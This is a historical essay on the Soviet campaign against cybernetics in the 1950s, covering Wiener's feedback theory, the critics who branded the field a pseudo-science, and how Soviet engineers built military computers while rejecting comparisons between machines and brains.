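# Soviet debates on cybernetics and what they show about ideology in judgments of machine intelligence

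## What cybernetics claimed and how Soviet science was governed

The Soviet debates on cybernetics ran from 1950 to the end of the 1980s and concerned a young American science and its claim that brains and machines work on the same principles. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, launched it with a book in 1948. In the early 1950s Soviet newspapers and philosophy journals condemned it as a pseudo-science (*lzhenauka*, the label for a field that officials judged both false and politically hostile). In 1961 the Communist Party wrote it into its programme as one of the sciences that would build communism, and by the 1970s Soviet administrators routinely used its language. The official judgment of the same claim reversed within about ten years, so the episode is a useful test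 of how far ideology decides what experts think about machine intelligence.

### From a gun turret to the brain

Wiener came to cybernetics through work on anti-aircraft fire. By 1940 aeroplanes flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of the shells fired at them, so a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be some seconds later. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict this position from the plane's past track. They thought this was possible because a pilot has less freedom than he seems to have. Too sharp a turn will knock him unconscious or break up the plane, and under fire he tends to fall back on his training. Peter Asaro reports in a historical essay on cybernetics that the predictor never worked very well. Working on it nevertheless persuaded Wiener and Bigelow that feedback was fundamental to self-regulation.

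Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, explains feedback through the case of a motion that has to follow a set pattern. The difference between the pattern and the motion actually performed becomes a new input, and this input drives the moving part closer to the pattern. Take a gun turret that must swing through 50 degrees. Without feedback, the crew gives the motor a fixed push that is right for a warm day. On a cold day the grease stiffens, and if the same push now moves the gun half as far, it stops at 25 degrees. With feedback, a gauge measures the gun's angle and the remaining error drives the motor. Write X for the ordered angle, A for the strength of the motor (how far it turns the gun for each degree of error) and λ for the fraction of the output that returns to the input. The motor then receives X minus λ times the output, which gives Wiener's formula:

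output = X × A / (1 + λA)

If λ is 1 and A is 100, the gun settles at 49.5 degrees. If the cold halves the motor's strength, cutting A to 50, the gun settles at 49.0 degrees, half a degree lower.

Feedback can also wreck a system. When a strong correction arrives late, the gun swings past its mark, the next correction throws it too far back, and the swings may grow until the mechanism breaks down. In the formula, this happens where λA equals −1 and the denominator is zero, because the delay has reversed the correction, so it adds to the error.

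Wiener and Bigelow suspected that a hand reaching for a pencil works in the same way, with nerves signaling at each instant how far it still has to go. If so, some patients should show the same breakdown, overshooting when they reach for something and then swinging back and forth out of control. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness has this effect, and he immediately named purpose tremor, which often goes with injury to the cerebellum. Wiener and Rosenblueth later loaded a cat's thigh muscle until a tap set it twitching rhythmically. Using measurements of single nerve impulses and the methods of control engineers, they calculated a rate of about 13.9 twitches a second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30 and mostly lay between 12 and 17. Wiener thought the agreement excellent, which is generous, but the calculation did test the analogy, because its result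 could have been badly wrong.

Wiener connected feedback to computers through the idea of the message. A system that corrects itself has to send messages, and Wiener measured their information in decisions between two equally probable alternatives. A nerve cell either fires or stays at rest, just as a binary digit is either 1 or 0. A synapse, the junction between nerve cells, determines which combinations of incoming impulses will make the next cell fire, and so works like a relay in a computing machine. Short-term memory might consist of impulses circulating in a closed loop, and lasting memory of changes in how easily synapses pass impulses on. Engineers could make vacuum tubes change in the same way, so Wiener saw nothing to stop a computer from acquiring conditioned reflexes like those of the dogs that the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had trained to salivate at a signal.

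Wiener hedged much of this. He wrote only that the conditioned reflex could work the way his sketch of learning described. He compared the brain to a single run of a computer, because operators clear a computer between runs but a brain is never cleared. When the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to apply cybernetics to social problems, he did not expect much from it, because social statistics cover short periods and the conditions behind them keep changing. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) describes biologists and social scientists who took the field's metaphors literally and pushed it further than Wiener and his colleagues had envisioned.

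One of Wiener's forecasts had political implications. He wrote that automatic factories were "bound to devalue the human brain", at least for routine decisions, as steam shovels had devalued the human arm. His remedy was a society based on something other than buying and selling, and he took his warning to American trade unionists.

### Mechanicism and idealism

Soviet critics judged all this by dialectical materialism, the official philosophy. Its adherents held that matter is primary, that mind arises from it, and that life, thought and society differ in kind from simpler forms of matter and follow their own laws. A theorist could therefore make two opposite errors. Mechanicism reduced life, mind or society to mechanical processes, while idealism treated something non-material as basic.

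The historian Slava Gerovitch (2001), in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*, records that Soviet critics called cybernetics both mechanistic, for allegedly reducing social and biological phenomena to mechanical ones, and idealistic, for postulating non-material entities such as information and replacing reality with formulae. In a later essay for the magazine Nautilus, he describes the field as "doubly guilty" in its critics' eyes. Wiener had remarked in passing that "information is information, not matter or energy", and his critics exaggerated the remark into a denial that information had anything to do with matter.

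The charges of mechanicism and idealism are more compatible than they seem. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) quotes an author who, writing as "Materialist" in 1953, accused cyberneticians of extending the principles of computing machines to nature and society without regard for "their qualitative peculiarities". He called this "mechanicism turning into idealism". The reasoning is roughly that someone who says a nerve, a vacuum tube and a government office all do the same thing makes the mechanicist's mistake of ignoring the differences between them. This leaves only a pattern of signals that might exist in any material. If he then says that this pattern is what thinking really is, he treats the material as irrelevant and becomes an idealist.

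Wiener's comparison does set aside the difference between flesh and metal, and a person who thinks that difference matters to thought can reasonably object on philosophical grounds. But the double charge was close to useless for judging a scientific theory. It would fit almost any mathematical theory that covers more than one kind of thing, and it gave critics no way to find out whether a particular analogy held. The cat experiment tested one such analogy, and neither charge bears on its result.

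### Two orders and the people who enforced them

The difficulty for the people who built computers came from two conflicting demands, not from philosophy alone. In February 1946 Stalin told Soviet scientists "not only to overtake but to surpass" foreign science in the near future. In March 1949 the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, instructed the editors of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* to criticise bourgeois trends in science and technology. In May 1952 the Institute of Philosophy promised to "criticize and destroy" reactionary philosophical trends from capitalist countries. Gerovitch sums these up in two slogans, "Overtake and Surpass!" and "Criticize and Destroy!"

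Mikhail Lavrent'ev, who ran Moscow's Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computer Technology, warned his staff in September 1950 that Soviet computing was 10 to 15 years behind the Americans and had five years to catch up. In December 1952 a leader of the institute's Party organisation told them that one of their most important tasks was to rid science of metaphysics and idealism. To catch up they had to borrow from the West, which risked the accusation of "kowtowing", but a scientist who ignored Western work could be suspected of holding Soviet science back on purpose.

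Soviet philosophers taught both that science is a product of social and political forces and that it is objective truth about nature, so Marxist theory did not settle how to judge Western theories. Some scientists, above all the followers of Trofim Lysenko in biology, relied on the first idea and attacked Western theories as enemy politics. Many physicists and mathematicians relied on the second. They split a Western theory into a neutral technical core, which they kept, and a philosophical shell, which they condemned. Gerovitch calls this de-ideologization.

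No single office enforced the two orders. The Science Department of the Party's Central Committee received complaints and appeals. Glavlit, the state censor, kept secrets out of print. The Academy of Sciences ran the leading research institutes and was involved in both orders, since it included the Institute of Philosophy and Lavrent'ev's computer institute. Industrial ministries ran laboratories that competed with the Academy's.

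The case of Fedor Maiorov, head of a department at the Moscow Mechanical Institute, shows how these bodies interacted. In 1949 he submitted the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers, compiled entirely from published sources. Glavlit blocked its publication. After two years he appealed to the Science Department, which asked the Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction for its opinion. The ministry, which was then building a large computer in competition with the Academy, replied that only the Military Publishing House could issue the book, and only as a classified work. The Party officials accepted this.

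Supervision of ideas was looser and relied more on discussion. Institutes held philosophy seminars to instil correct principles in their researchers. At one in March 1954, mathematicians discussed the draft introduction to a survey of their subject. One speaker wanted to play down the American contributions, arguing that America had no progressive science left. Another answered that most American mathematicians came from ordinary families and had nothing to do with Wall Street. The introduction, published in 1956, mentioned two American mathematicians, both to criticise their definition of geometry. Soviet authors also read attacks published in journals as signals from above, even when there was none. Peters finds no direct evidence that Stalin took part in the campaign against cybernetics.

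### The story in outline

In *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, Gerovitch (2002) describes how Soviet cybernetics went from pseudo-science to "science in the service of communism" to shallow fashion. Peters summarises these three periods, which match the rule of three Soviet leaders.

| Years | Leader | Official attitude | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1953 | Stalin | Rejection | Press attacks from 1950 |
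| 1955–1964 | Khrushchev | Embrace, as a science of reform | Defence in a leading philosophy journal, 1955; Party Programme, 1961 |
| 1964–1980 | Brezhnev | Use in support of the existing order | Computerised management systems of the 1970s, which left the hierarchy of management as it was |

The year 1954 falls between periods, because attacks were still appearing while scientists had begun to argue for a change of line. The periods match the changes of leader, but politics may not be the whole explanation, because computing also advanced in these years. The first Soviet stored-program computer began work in December 1951, and larger machines were doing calculations for nuclear weapons and missiles from 1953. By 1955 the country had both a freer press and computers that had proved useful, so the dates alone cannot show which of the two changed opinion.

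### Four ways to shape a verdict

Historians disagree about what Soviet ideology was. Alexander Vucinich wrote of its triumph over science under a totalitarian state, while Mark Adams treats it as a flexible language in which the Party, government and scientists negotiated. Each can be true of different people, so it is more useful to ask what pressure each expert was under. The kind of pressure does not determine whether an expert's verdict was correct. Wiener, who was not censored, doubted that cybernetics could do much for society, and so did Soviet philosophers whose job was to attack him.

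An expert may sincerely believe a doctrine. Someone convinced that thought differs in kind from mechanism will doubt thinking machines in private as well as in print, and will still doubt them after censorship eases. Peters notes that many Soviet scientists found genuine inspiration in dialectical materialism, so not every appeal to it was a pose.

Limits on what people may say can change their words without changing their opinions. Gerovitch borrows George Orwell's word "newspeak" for the official vocabulary of the Stalin years, and a review of his book in Computing Reviews explains that people had to justify any public undertaking in that vocabulary. A gap between what someone publishes and what he does or says in private is a sign of such limits.

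The interests of an employer or patron can lead two experts to judge the same facts differently. In 1951 a Soviet newspaper ran an article on computing. Lavrent'ev complained to the Central Committee that it made the country look about ten years behind the United States. Petr Parshin, the minister whose engineers were competing with Lavrent'ev's, complained that it gave away state secrets. Philosophy played no part in this quarrel. Opinions shaped by such interests tend to match the institution's, and they may change when a person changes jobs.

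Finally, somebody may control who sees the evidence. After the first press attack in 1950, libraries withdrew Wiener's book from general circulation, and the Russian translation came ten years late. A critic without access to the book might be honest, free to speak and disinterested, and still get cybernetics wrong. The sign of this problem is a verdict that changes once the critic reads the source. The three specialists who defended cybernetics in print in 1955 had found Wiener's work in the classified sections of military research libraries. They also worked in military computing, so their employer's interest would explain their defence about as well as their reading does.

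## The press campaign against cybernetics, 1950–1954

On 4 May 1950 Boris Agapov, science editor of the Moscow newspaper *Literaturnaya gazeta*, published "Mark III, a Calculator", a satire on American excitement over "thinking machines". Other writers took up the attack, and by 1954 its conclusions had appeared in a Soviet dictionary of philosophy. Agapov had not read Wiener. In Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), Gerovitch infers from the article that everything Agapov knew about the subject came from the 23 January 1950 issue of *Time*, perhaps mostly from its cover. The cover showed the Harvard Mark III, a computer intended for the US Navy, dressed in uniform, with the line "Can Man Build a Superman?"

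### How the charge grew

Agapov wrote more about American capitalism than about computers. He described the capitalist's "sweet dream" of replacing class-conscious workers, and soldiers who might refuse to fight, with obedient robots, and he mocked businessmen for loving information as American patients love patented pills. He could tell his readers little about Wiener except that he was old and fleshy and smoked cigars, as Peters records. Alexander Sergeev points out in T-invariant's *How the USSR missed the IT revolution* that Agapov never used the word "cybernetics". The *Time* story was more careful than its cover. Its writer reported that experts disagreed about whether computers think, and that both sides thought the answer depended on what "thinking" means.

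Gerovitch and Peters write that libraries withdrew Wiener's book after Agapov's article, but other accounts differ on when and why this happened. Pospelov and Fet (1998), in *Очерки истории информатики в России* (a collection of essays and documents on Soviet computing), say libraries withdrew it because Wiener's single scheme of control for organisms, machines and societies contradicted dialectical materialism. The philosopher Alexander Krushanov, in *К истории кибернетики в СССР* (2021), has no doubt that copies went into closed storage as soon as they arrived, as was customary.

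The next critic was Mikhail Yaroshevsky, a psychologist who had taught the history of psychology at Moscow State University. In a 1951 collection called *Against the Philosophizing Henchmen of American and English Imperialism*, he accused Wiener of reducing thought to formal operations with signs, which moved the attack from robots to the theory of mind. The volume grouped Wiener with the logicians Bertrand Russell, Alfred North Whitehead and Rudolf Carnap as "semantic obscurantists". This line of criticism began before the quarrel over cybernetics. In March 1950, two months before Agapov's satire, the journal *Voprosy filosofii* (Questions of Philosophy) had published an attack on mathematical logic in response to Russian translations of two Western textbooks.

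Yaroshevsky also cited Wiener's remark that automation would devalue the human brain, and wrote that "semanticists-cannibals" concluded from it that most of humanity must be exterminated. Gerovitch finds that Yaroshevsky had not read Wiener either and took most of his case from Agapov. He could have found the remark about the brain in the *Time* story. In *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, Gerovitch traces the criticisms that came out of the Institute of Philosophy to the 1949 volume of *ETC*, an American journal of general semantics, which would explain why Wiener was grouped with the "semanticists".

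In April 1952 Yaroshevsky published "Cybernetics, a 'Science' of Obscurantists", again in *Literaturnaya gazeta*. He wrote that American imperialism was using everything it could to advance its plans, including bombs, plague fleas and philosophical ignoramuses, and that the ignoramuses had concocted cybernetics. Other articles followed, with titles such as "The Science of Modern Slaveholders" and "Cybernetics, or the Longing for Mechanical Soldiers". Shilov and Kitov (2021) reprint eight texts from the campaign, two of them by Bernard Bykhovsky, in *Анатолий Иванович Китов*, a volume about the computer pioneer Anatoly Kitov.

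The most elaborate attack, *Кому служит кибернетика* ("Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?"), appeared in *Voprosy filosofii* in 1953, some months after Stalin's death. Its author signed himself "Materialist". The journalist Boris Burda, in *How Cybernetics Ceased to Be a Pseudoscience*, identifies him as a psychiatrist who opposed genetics, but gives no source. Ignorance cannot explain the attack, because "Materialist" cited the 1949 printing of Wiener's book and, according to Gerovitch, was the only Soviet critic to quote it directly. He had also read Edmund Berkeley on "giant brains", a 1951 article by John Wisdom in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, and a French Marxist critique that was only months old.

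"Materialist" quoted Wiener's book selectively. Wiener had written that after the second industrial revolution a person of average ability would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. "Materialist" quoted this as the gloomy prospect that cybernetics offers to workers, but left out the next sentence, in which Wiener calls for a society based on values other than buying and selling. Wiener had also set a limit on his own theory by warning against expecting too much of the social sciences. "Materialist" quoted this warning as a denial that society has objective laws, then accused Wiener of trusting computers to put society right. He also distorted a suggestion by the American admiral Turner Joy that a machine might one day help to analyse international problems, claiming that Joy wanted to send machines to the conference table in place of diplomats.

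The fourth edition of the *Concise Philosophical Dictionary*, edited by Mark Rozental and Pavel Yudin, followed in 1954. Its entry defined cybernetics as "a reactionary pseudoscience" that turned workers into an extension of the machine and served the instigators of a new world war. The entry added almost nothing to the argument, but it turned a polemic into a definition that students could look up and lecturers could safely repeat. Krushanov calls the entry abusive and thin, and says that it is the attack people still remember and that it practically copied the vocabulary of Lysenko's speech against genetics.

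### The objections without the abuse

Admirers of the new machines compared them with brains by counting parts. The British professor John Young called the brain a giant computing machine with 15 billion cells, against 23,000 valves in the largest machine at the time. The American physicist Louis Ridenour was more cautious and put the most complex computer on the level of a flatworm's nervous system. "Materialist" replied that both men had missed the point because brains and machines differ in kind, which is a defensible argument.

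"Materialist" used Pavlov's work to explain how people differ from computers. Animals and people both respond to sights and sounds that signal food or danger. People also respond to words, which Pavlov called the second signal system. Words let people abstract from particular signals and generalise over them, which makes science possible. A computer, "Materialist" wrote, regulates itself through connections that people have designed down to the last screw, and it can act only on their instructions. A stronger version of his argument would add that people learn words from one another, so thought depends on living among other people, which an engineer does not reproduce by copying the switching of nerve cells.

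One could doubt the analogy without being a Marxist. "Materialist" could quote the French physicist Louis de Broglie, who thought it wrong to equate the machines' work with thinking because they could not be credited with a consciousness like ours. Wisdom thought cybernetics was an advance on Pavlov but conceded that it left out the mental side of action. Even if the likeness between valves and nerve cells worked well for tremors and muscle twitches, it was weak evidence about thought.

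"Materialist" never named a task that a machine must fail at because it lacks the second signal system, so nobody could have used his argument to predict anything. He also wrote that all brain activity is a reflex, a response strictly determined by outside influences. If so, the brain follows laws, and he needed to explain why no machine could follow the same ones. He supposed that Wiener's claim about conditioned reflexes referred to a small self-steering device by the British researcher Grey Walter, which moved towards faint lights and away from bright ones. Wiener had actually argued from vacuum tubes whose behaviour changes with use.

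The clearest sign that "Materialist" judged cybernetics by its proponents' politics is his treatment of Julien Offray de La Mettrie, the eighteenth-century French author of *Man a Machine*, who had made much the same claim. "Materialist" complained that the cyberneticians had thrown science back two hundred years, to La Mettrie's views, yet he excused La Mettrie. He wrote that the older analogy was mechanistic but had a progressive tendency, because La Mettrie aimed it against belief in divine forces. He argued that the cyberneticians, by contrast, wanted to degrade people and replace them.

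The second serious objection concerned work and war. Private owners of automatic factories would no longer need workers, who would then be unable to strike. "Materialist" pictured the capitalist's delight at production without strikes or revolutionary uprisings. He also asked who would buy the factories' goods if most people earned no wages from them. Agapov's point about soldiers is similar, since robots, unlike conscripts, cannot refuse to fire. These are good questions about who owns machines. Wiener had already asked the first, which the Soviet critics either did not know or did not mention.

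The charge of militarism was partly accurate. Drawing on Berkeley, "Materialist" reported that Harvard's computing laboratory worked for the navy and Pennsylvania's for the army, and that the army's ballistics laboratory had bought machines from Bell. He did not mention that Wiener had refused to do military research since Hiroshima, and he could not have mentioned in print that Soviet engineers were also building computers for military use.

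### A sham and a weapon

The two objections conflict. If a machine cannot do what a brain does, workers have little to fear from it, and if it can replace them in the factory, much of the case against the analogy fails. "Materialist" saw the difficulty and answered that humanity was in no danger, because cybernetics was a pseudo-science that would perish even before imperialism did. A page later he wrote that cybernetics carries "all its indisputable practical achievements" in building computers to the altar of war.

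A defender could reply that the article is consistent because "Materialist" accepted computers as real and useful and rejected only the theory that brains and societies work like them. André Lentin, the French Marxist whom "Materialist" cited with approval, drew the same line and called cybernetics a mystification outside technology. "Materialist" himself praised the machines without reserve, claiming that they never made mistakes and that engineers could use them to design bridges and tall buildings in a fraction of the usual time. His distinction between the machines and the theory is close to the separation of core from shell that Gerovitch calls de-ideologization.

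Distinguishing the machine from the theory does not make the rest of the campaign consistent. A critic who drew that distinction should have credited engineers with the machines' achievements, but "Materialist" credited cybernetics. The dictionary describes the replacement of living people by machines as an imperialist "utopia", but also describes warmongers using cybernetics in their practical affairs. Gerovitch notes that critics called cybernetics both utopian and dystopian, and both a pseudo-science and a dangerous weapon. Such contradictions arise easily when each writer takes accusations from the last and nobody has to reconcile them.

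### Order, quota or echo

Historians disagree about what drove the campaign. In *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, Gerovitch argues that it was self-reinforcing. After the founding of NATO in 1949, the Party's propaganda department told the press to step up its attacks on America, and editors went looking for material. He says no authority commissioned Agapov's article, but other writers in a frightened press took it for a signal from above. "Each critic carried criticism one step further," he writes, until cybernetics seemed the full embodiment of imperialist ideology.

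Shilov's *Reefs of Myths* (2014) sees more central direction in the campaign. He attributes such campaigns to Soviet ideology's claim to be the only valid one, which repeatedly set ideologists against scientists. He counts only about ten publications against cybernetics but treats them as a strict directive to action from the central ideological organs. He doubts that Agapov's article mattered much and dates the start of the campaign to Yaroshevsky's 1952 headline. The small number of publications is consistent with his view, since one verdict in the right journal could bind everybody, but it is hard to reconcile with Peters's phrase "a deluge of popular titles".

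The seniority of the newspaper's editors gives Shilov some support. When *Literaturnaya gazeta* published Yaroshevsky's article in 1952, its board included the writer Konstantin Simonov, who was editor-in-chief, and Alexander Korneichuk, who chaired the parliament of Soviet Ukraine. Such senior men would not have printed a political verdict carelessly. But their presence on the board shows only that powerful editors allowed the article, and editors under a general instruction to attack America would have allowed it without any order about cybernetics.

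Peters considers the campaign ordinary. In the same years Soviet authorities and critics also attacked classical genetics, Linus Pauling's resonance theory in chemistry, structural linguistics and Einstein's relativity, and the attacks on cybernetics were far from the most vicious. He thinks the campaign's motive was anti-American and sees "nothing particularly anticybernetic" about it. He relies partly on Ilia Novik, who later wrote on the philosophy of cybernetics. Novik, who called cybernetics "a normal pseudo-science", recalled that the critics berated it with a certain indifference and even fatigue.

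Krushanov goes further and doubts that philosophers ran a campaign at all. He argues that the Party apparatus could not have started one in 1953, because Stalin was dead, his successors were fighting for power, and nobody was in a position to give the order. He guesses that Fedor Konstantinov, who had become editor of *Voprosy filosofii* in 1952, wanted to mark his arrival with a conspicuous ideological act. He also repeats a story that one of the engineers behind the first Soviet computer wrote the dictionary entry. The story deserves little weight, because it comes from an anonymous informant through a 2016 book whose author does not vouch for it. Krushanov works at the Institute of Philosophy and is defending his predecessors there, and his argument about 1953 leaves out everything printed while Stalin was alive.

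Stalin seems to have had little to do with the press campaign. Yuri Zhdanov, who headed the Central Committee's Science Department at the time, recalled that Stalin "never opposed cybernetics" and did all he could to advance computer technology. Zhdanov had a reason to play down a campaign that took place while he held that post, and his recollection may be unreliable. There is support for his claim about computer technology, however. In January 1950 the government secretly ordered two large computers, and at Stalin's request the decree named the people responsible for each. Peters can only speculate that Stalin hated cybernetics as he hated all "imperialist pseudosciences".

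An order that named cybernetics would settle the dispute in Shilov's favour. Without one, the most likely explanation is that there was a general demand for anti-American articles, a journalist picked cybernetics as a target from a magazine, and a series of writers took each other's articles for official policy. The dictionary entry fits this explanation. It appeared after Stalin's death, when, if Krushanov is right, nobody could have ordered it, and its editors only needed to compile what others had already printed. Shilov is still right about the effect, because readers had good reason to treat a verdict in those journals as binding.

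The lack of resistance to the critics also mattered. Sergeev contrasts cybernetics with genetics, where Lysenko's followers were fighting rival biologists for control of institutes. Cybernetics had no Soviet school in 1950, so attacking it did not win anyone a laboratory or put anyone out of work. Critics could insult it at little risk, and the specialists who could have corrected them did secret military work. Kitov got permission to read Wiener in a closed library in 1952 and decided at once that the press was wrong, but his defence took three years to reach print.

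### Whether Yaroshevsky meant it

Yaroshevsky had reason to be afraid, and he may have written against cybernetics to protect himself. In 1938, during Stalin's terror, when he was a student in Leningrad, the police arrested him and tortured him into confessing that he had planned to blow up the Palace Bridge during the May Day parade and kill Andrei Zhdanov, the city's Party chief. He received a ten-year camp sentence but got out after the fall of Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the secret police. The authorities did not close his case until 1991.

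Sergeev, who tells this story in T-invariant, disagrees. He thinks Yaroshevsky wrote the article quite sincerely, and relies mainly on Yaroshevsky's own words as quoted by his pupil Arthur Petrovsky. Sergeev also describes an episode from the campaign against "cosmopolitans", the press and Party drive against intellectuals accused of looking to the West. The authorities wanted Yaroshevsky to inform on his teacher, the psychologist Sergei Rubinstein. Yaroshevsky gave up his posts at the university and the Institute of Philosophy, left for Tajikistan within two days, and taught in provincial colleges there for fifteen years.

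Yaroshevsky showed courage in the Tajikistan episode by refusing to denounce a teacher at the expense of his career, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that he meant his criticism of cybernetics. Insulting an American professor carried no such risk, and a man with an open criminal case might have been glad of the chance to prove his loyalty. Petrovsky's testimony is stronger evidence, though pupils tend to be kind to their teachers. His version is morally more flattering to Yaroshevsky than a story of writing to order, but intellectually less so, because it means Yaroshevsky sincerely believed that Wiener's ideas were nonsense.

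Yaroshevsky's objection was probably sincere, since a psychologist of his training could believe that a piece of metal does not think and that thought is more than operations with signs. But he could not have got the idea that most of humanity should be exterminated from Wiener, who wrote nothing of the kind and whom he had not read. His language about cannibals followed the customs of the Stalinist press.

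Yaroshevsky's later conduct suggests that his opposition to cybernetics was not a deep conviction. He changed his position when official opinion did. In a later article for *Literaturnaya gazeta*, where he had denounced cybernetics, he described Soviet computers as superior to American ones. A military prosecutor thought the phrase might have leaked state secrets and had him brought from Tajikistan to Moscow to explain it. Yaroshevsky said that he knew nothing about any real machine and had written the sentence out of Soviet patriotism. The prosecutor let him go but strictly advised him to express his patriotism in other ways.

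## How engineers built computers while disowning thinking machines, 1948–1955

The prosecutor who questioned Yaroshevsky had real Soviet computer projects to protect. While journalists mocked American "thinking machines", the Soviet government was secretly funding electronic computers as fast as its engineers could build them. The engineers followed American computing closely but dismissed any comparison between a computer and a brain as nonsense.

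### A director who was too slow

In 1948 the government founded the Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow and gave it three military assignments: wireless control of long-range missiles, an electrical simulator of such a missile, and ballistic tables for anti-aircraft fire. The acting director, Nikolai Bruevich, was an engineer with the rank of lieutenant general. He preferred analogue machines, which represent a number by a physical quantity such as a voltage. They were cheaper and easier to operate than digital computers, but less suited to the long and varied calculations that nuclear physicists needed.

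Bruevich lost his post because of this preference. Irina Krayneva's *К истории ИТМиВТ АН СССР* (2023), a short study of the institute's early years, prints two secret documents about his removal. Viktor Abakumov, the minister of state security, had complained about the institute, and a commission that included the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh inspected it in May and June 1949. That November the Academy's leaders told Georgy Malenkov, a secretary of the Central Committee, that the institute had until recently evaded work on an electronic computer. They wrote that scientists abroad relied mainly on such machines for calculations on atomic energy and jet technology, and they proposed Lavrent'ev as director.

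The Central Committee's propaganda department supported the proposal on 8 March 1950. Yuri Zhdanov was one of the two officials who signed, which gives some support to his later claim that Stalin's government favoured computers. Agapov's satire on the Harvard Mark III appeared eight weeks later. The department, which told the press to attack America, had just criticised a Soviet institute for neglecting the machines that Americans were building.

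Political suspicion did harm Soviet computing, but in this case it had nothing to do with thinking machines. The officials accused Bruevich of filling the institute with "politically dubious" people. They also complained that one laboratory was accumulating details of bombsights and long-range rockets through private contracts with military organisations. Several of the people they named were Jewish, and Krayneva connects their removal with the campaign against "cosmopolitans". Some had to leave Moscow. She doubts anybody in the Academy gained much, because Lavrent'ev inherited the same shortages of trained staff, materials and equipment.

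### The machines and their customers

The secret decree of January 1950 had already assigned two teams to work on large digital computers. Lavrent'ev and the engineer Sergei Lebedev were responsible for the Academy's machine, and Mikhail Lesechko and Iurii Bazilevskii for the one at Special Design Bureau No. 245, which belonged to the Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction. That September, Lavrent'ev told his staff that they were 10 to 15 years behind and showed them photographs of a new American military computer. The institute had employed 60 people in 1948, and by April 1952 Lebedev's laboratory alone had almost 150.

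Two smaller machines were running before either of the large ones, and their builders had little official help. Lebedev built the MESM (the Russian initials of "Small Electronic Calculating Machine") in Kiev with 12 designers and 15 technicians. The president of the Ukrainian Academy, a biologist, saw little use for it. In Moscow, nine people in Isaak Bruk's laboratory at the Energy Institute built the M-1 "semi-legally", as one of them recalled. Support came once the builders could show that computers were useful for weapons. Lebedev argued in an official report that a fast computer could steer a missile by recalculating its path in flight.

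| Machine | Builder | In use | Early work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESM | Lebedev's group, Kiev | December 1951 | Urgent military calculations; mathematicians travelled from Moscow to use it |
| M-1 | Bruk's laboratory, Moscow | Early 1952 | Nuclear weapons design |
| STRELA ("Arrow") | Ministry's Special Design Bureau No. 245 | 1953 | Nuclear physics, missile ballistics, air defence |
| BESM ("Large High-Speed Electronic Calculating Machine") | Academy's computer institute | 1955, at the Academy's Computation Centre | Mostly military clients |

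According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, the STRELA had 6,200 vacuum tubes and 60,000 crystal diodes, drew 150 kilowatts and filled 300 square metres. TechRadar's *Secrets of Communist computing* gives its speed as 2,000 instructions a second. Gerovitch writes in Nautilus that the ministry's factory made seven, all of which went to military work. At the bureau that designed the missile defences around Moscow, one of the first problems was to work out how the chance of destroying a target depends on the way a fragmentation warhead explodes.

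### Condemning the analogy and keeping the machine

Engineers who depended on American publications had to show that they were not importing American ideology. The mathematician Aleksandr Aleksandrov gave a clear example of this de-ideologization in the popular magazine *Priroda* in 1951 and 1952. He condemned Western formalists, who base mathematics on logical consistency, for detaching it from material reality. He then advised Soviet mathematicians to go on developing formal logic, because logical consistency makes mathematical theories powerful.

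In a secret report of 1952, Lebedev and Keldysh noted that the "bourgeois press" often compared the working of a computer with that of the human brain, and called such claims "totally absurd." They reported that the Americans had 11 large computers in operation and 10 more under construction, while the Soviet Union had 3 under construction. They called for urgent measures to close the gap. Dismissing what American journalists wrote about computers left them free to use American computers as the standard to meet.

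Translators had to be more careful, since their readers would see the Western author's own words. In 1952 a Moscow publisher issued a translation of the American book *High-Speed Computing Devices*. Its editor, Dmitrii Panov, wrote in the preface that he had removed all "dubious analogies between people and machines". A year later, Claude Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" appeared in Russian. Shannon, an American engineer, had worked out how much information a noisy channel can carry. The editor of the Russian edition, Nikolai Zheleznov, renamed the work "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission".

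Zheleznov's preface is as abusive as the newspapers. He called cybernetics a pseudo-science produced by "science reactionaries and philosophizing ignoramuses" and mocked Wiener for speaking of the "channel capacity" of the human brain. But he used this abuse to defend the theory he was publishing. He said it had great scientific and practical importance and complained that such people "cast a shadow" on it. Censors seem to have found such prefaces sufficient. Gerovitch finds that most Western computing texts appeared in Russian within two years, while Wiener's *Cybernetics* took ten.

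Engineers also changed their vocabulary. In 1951 a colleague advised Lebedev not to write "logical operations", because logic was the philosophers' subject. Authors replaced "information" with "data", "memory" with "storage" and "servomechanism" with "tracking device". These changes did not affect any circuits or equations, but the new title of Shannon's paper made his theory appear to be only about electrical signals. The theory applies to messages of any kind, but the title gave Russian biologists and linguists no reason to read it.

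### Why the computer stayed a calculator

Gerovitch argues that this caution seriously limited how Soviet computers were used. Soviet specialists presented the computer as a giant calculator for mathematical physics and played down its uses in economics, sociology and biology, while American manufacturers were turning it into a machine for processing business records. Gerovitch also attributes these limits to military demand and secrecy, and the evidence for those two causes is stronger than the evidence for ideology, at least outside biology.

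In February 1955 the government created a Computation Centre at the Academy and equipped it with one STRELA and one BESM. By Gerovitch's account, it was the only ostensibly civilian computation centre of the decade. A commission set up that September recommended reserving at least 20 per cent of the computer time for unclassified science, but its members were all leading defence researchers, who mostly ignored the recommendation and often quietly divided the hours among themselves. Even so, they ran short of time, and in December 1955 Keldysh protested that 140 hours for the month were "clearly insufficient" for his weapons mathematicians and asked for at least 50 a week, over 50 per cent more.

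The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko, who worked on the BESM in the mid-1950s, remembered nuclear physicists using it by day and rocket designers by night. Other fields got little time, perhaps five minutes for theoretical astronomy and half an hour for the chemical industry. Nobody had accused astronomers or chemists of wanting a mechanical brain for their calculations, so fear of cybernetics cannot explain why they got so little. A leading philosophy journal had also printed a defence of cybernetics by then.

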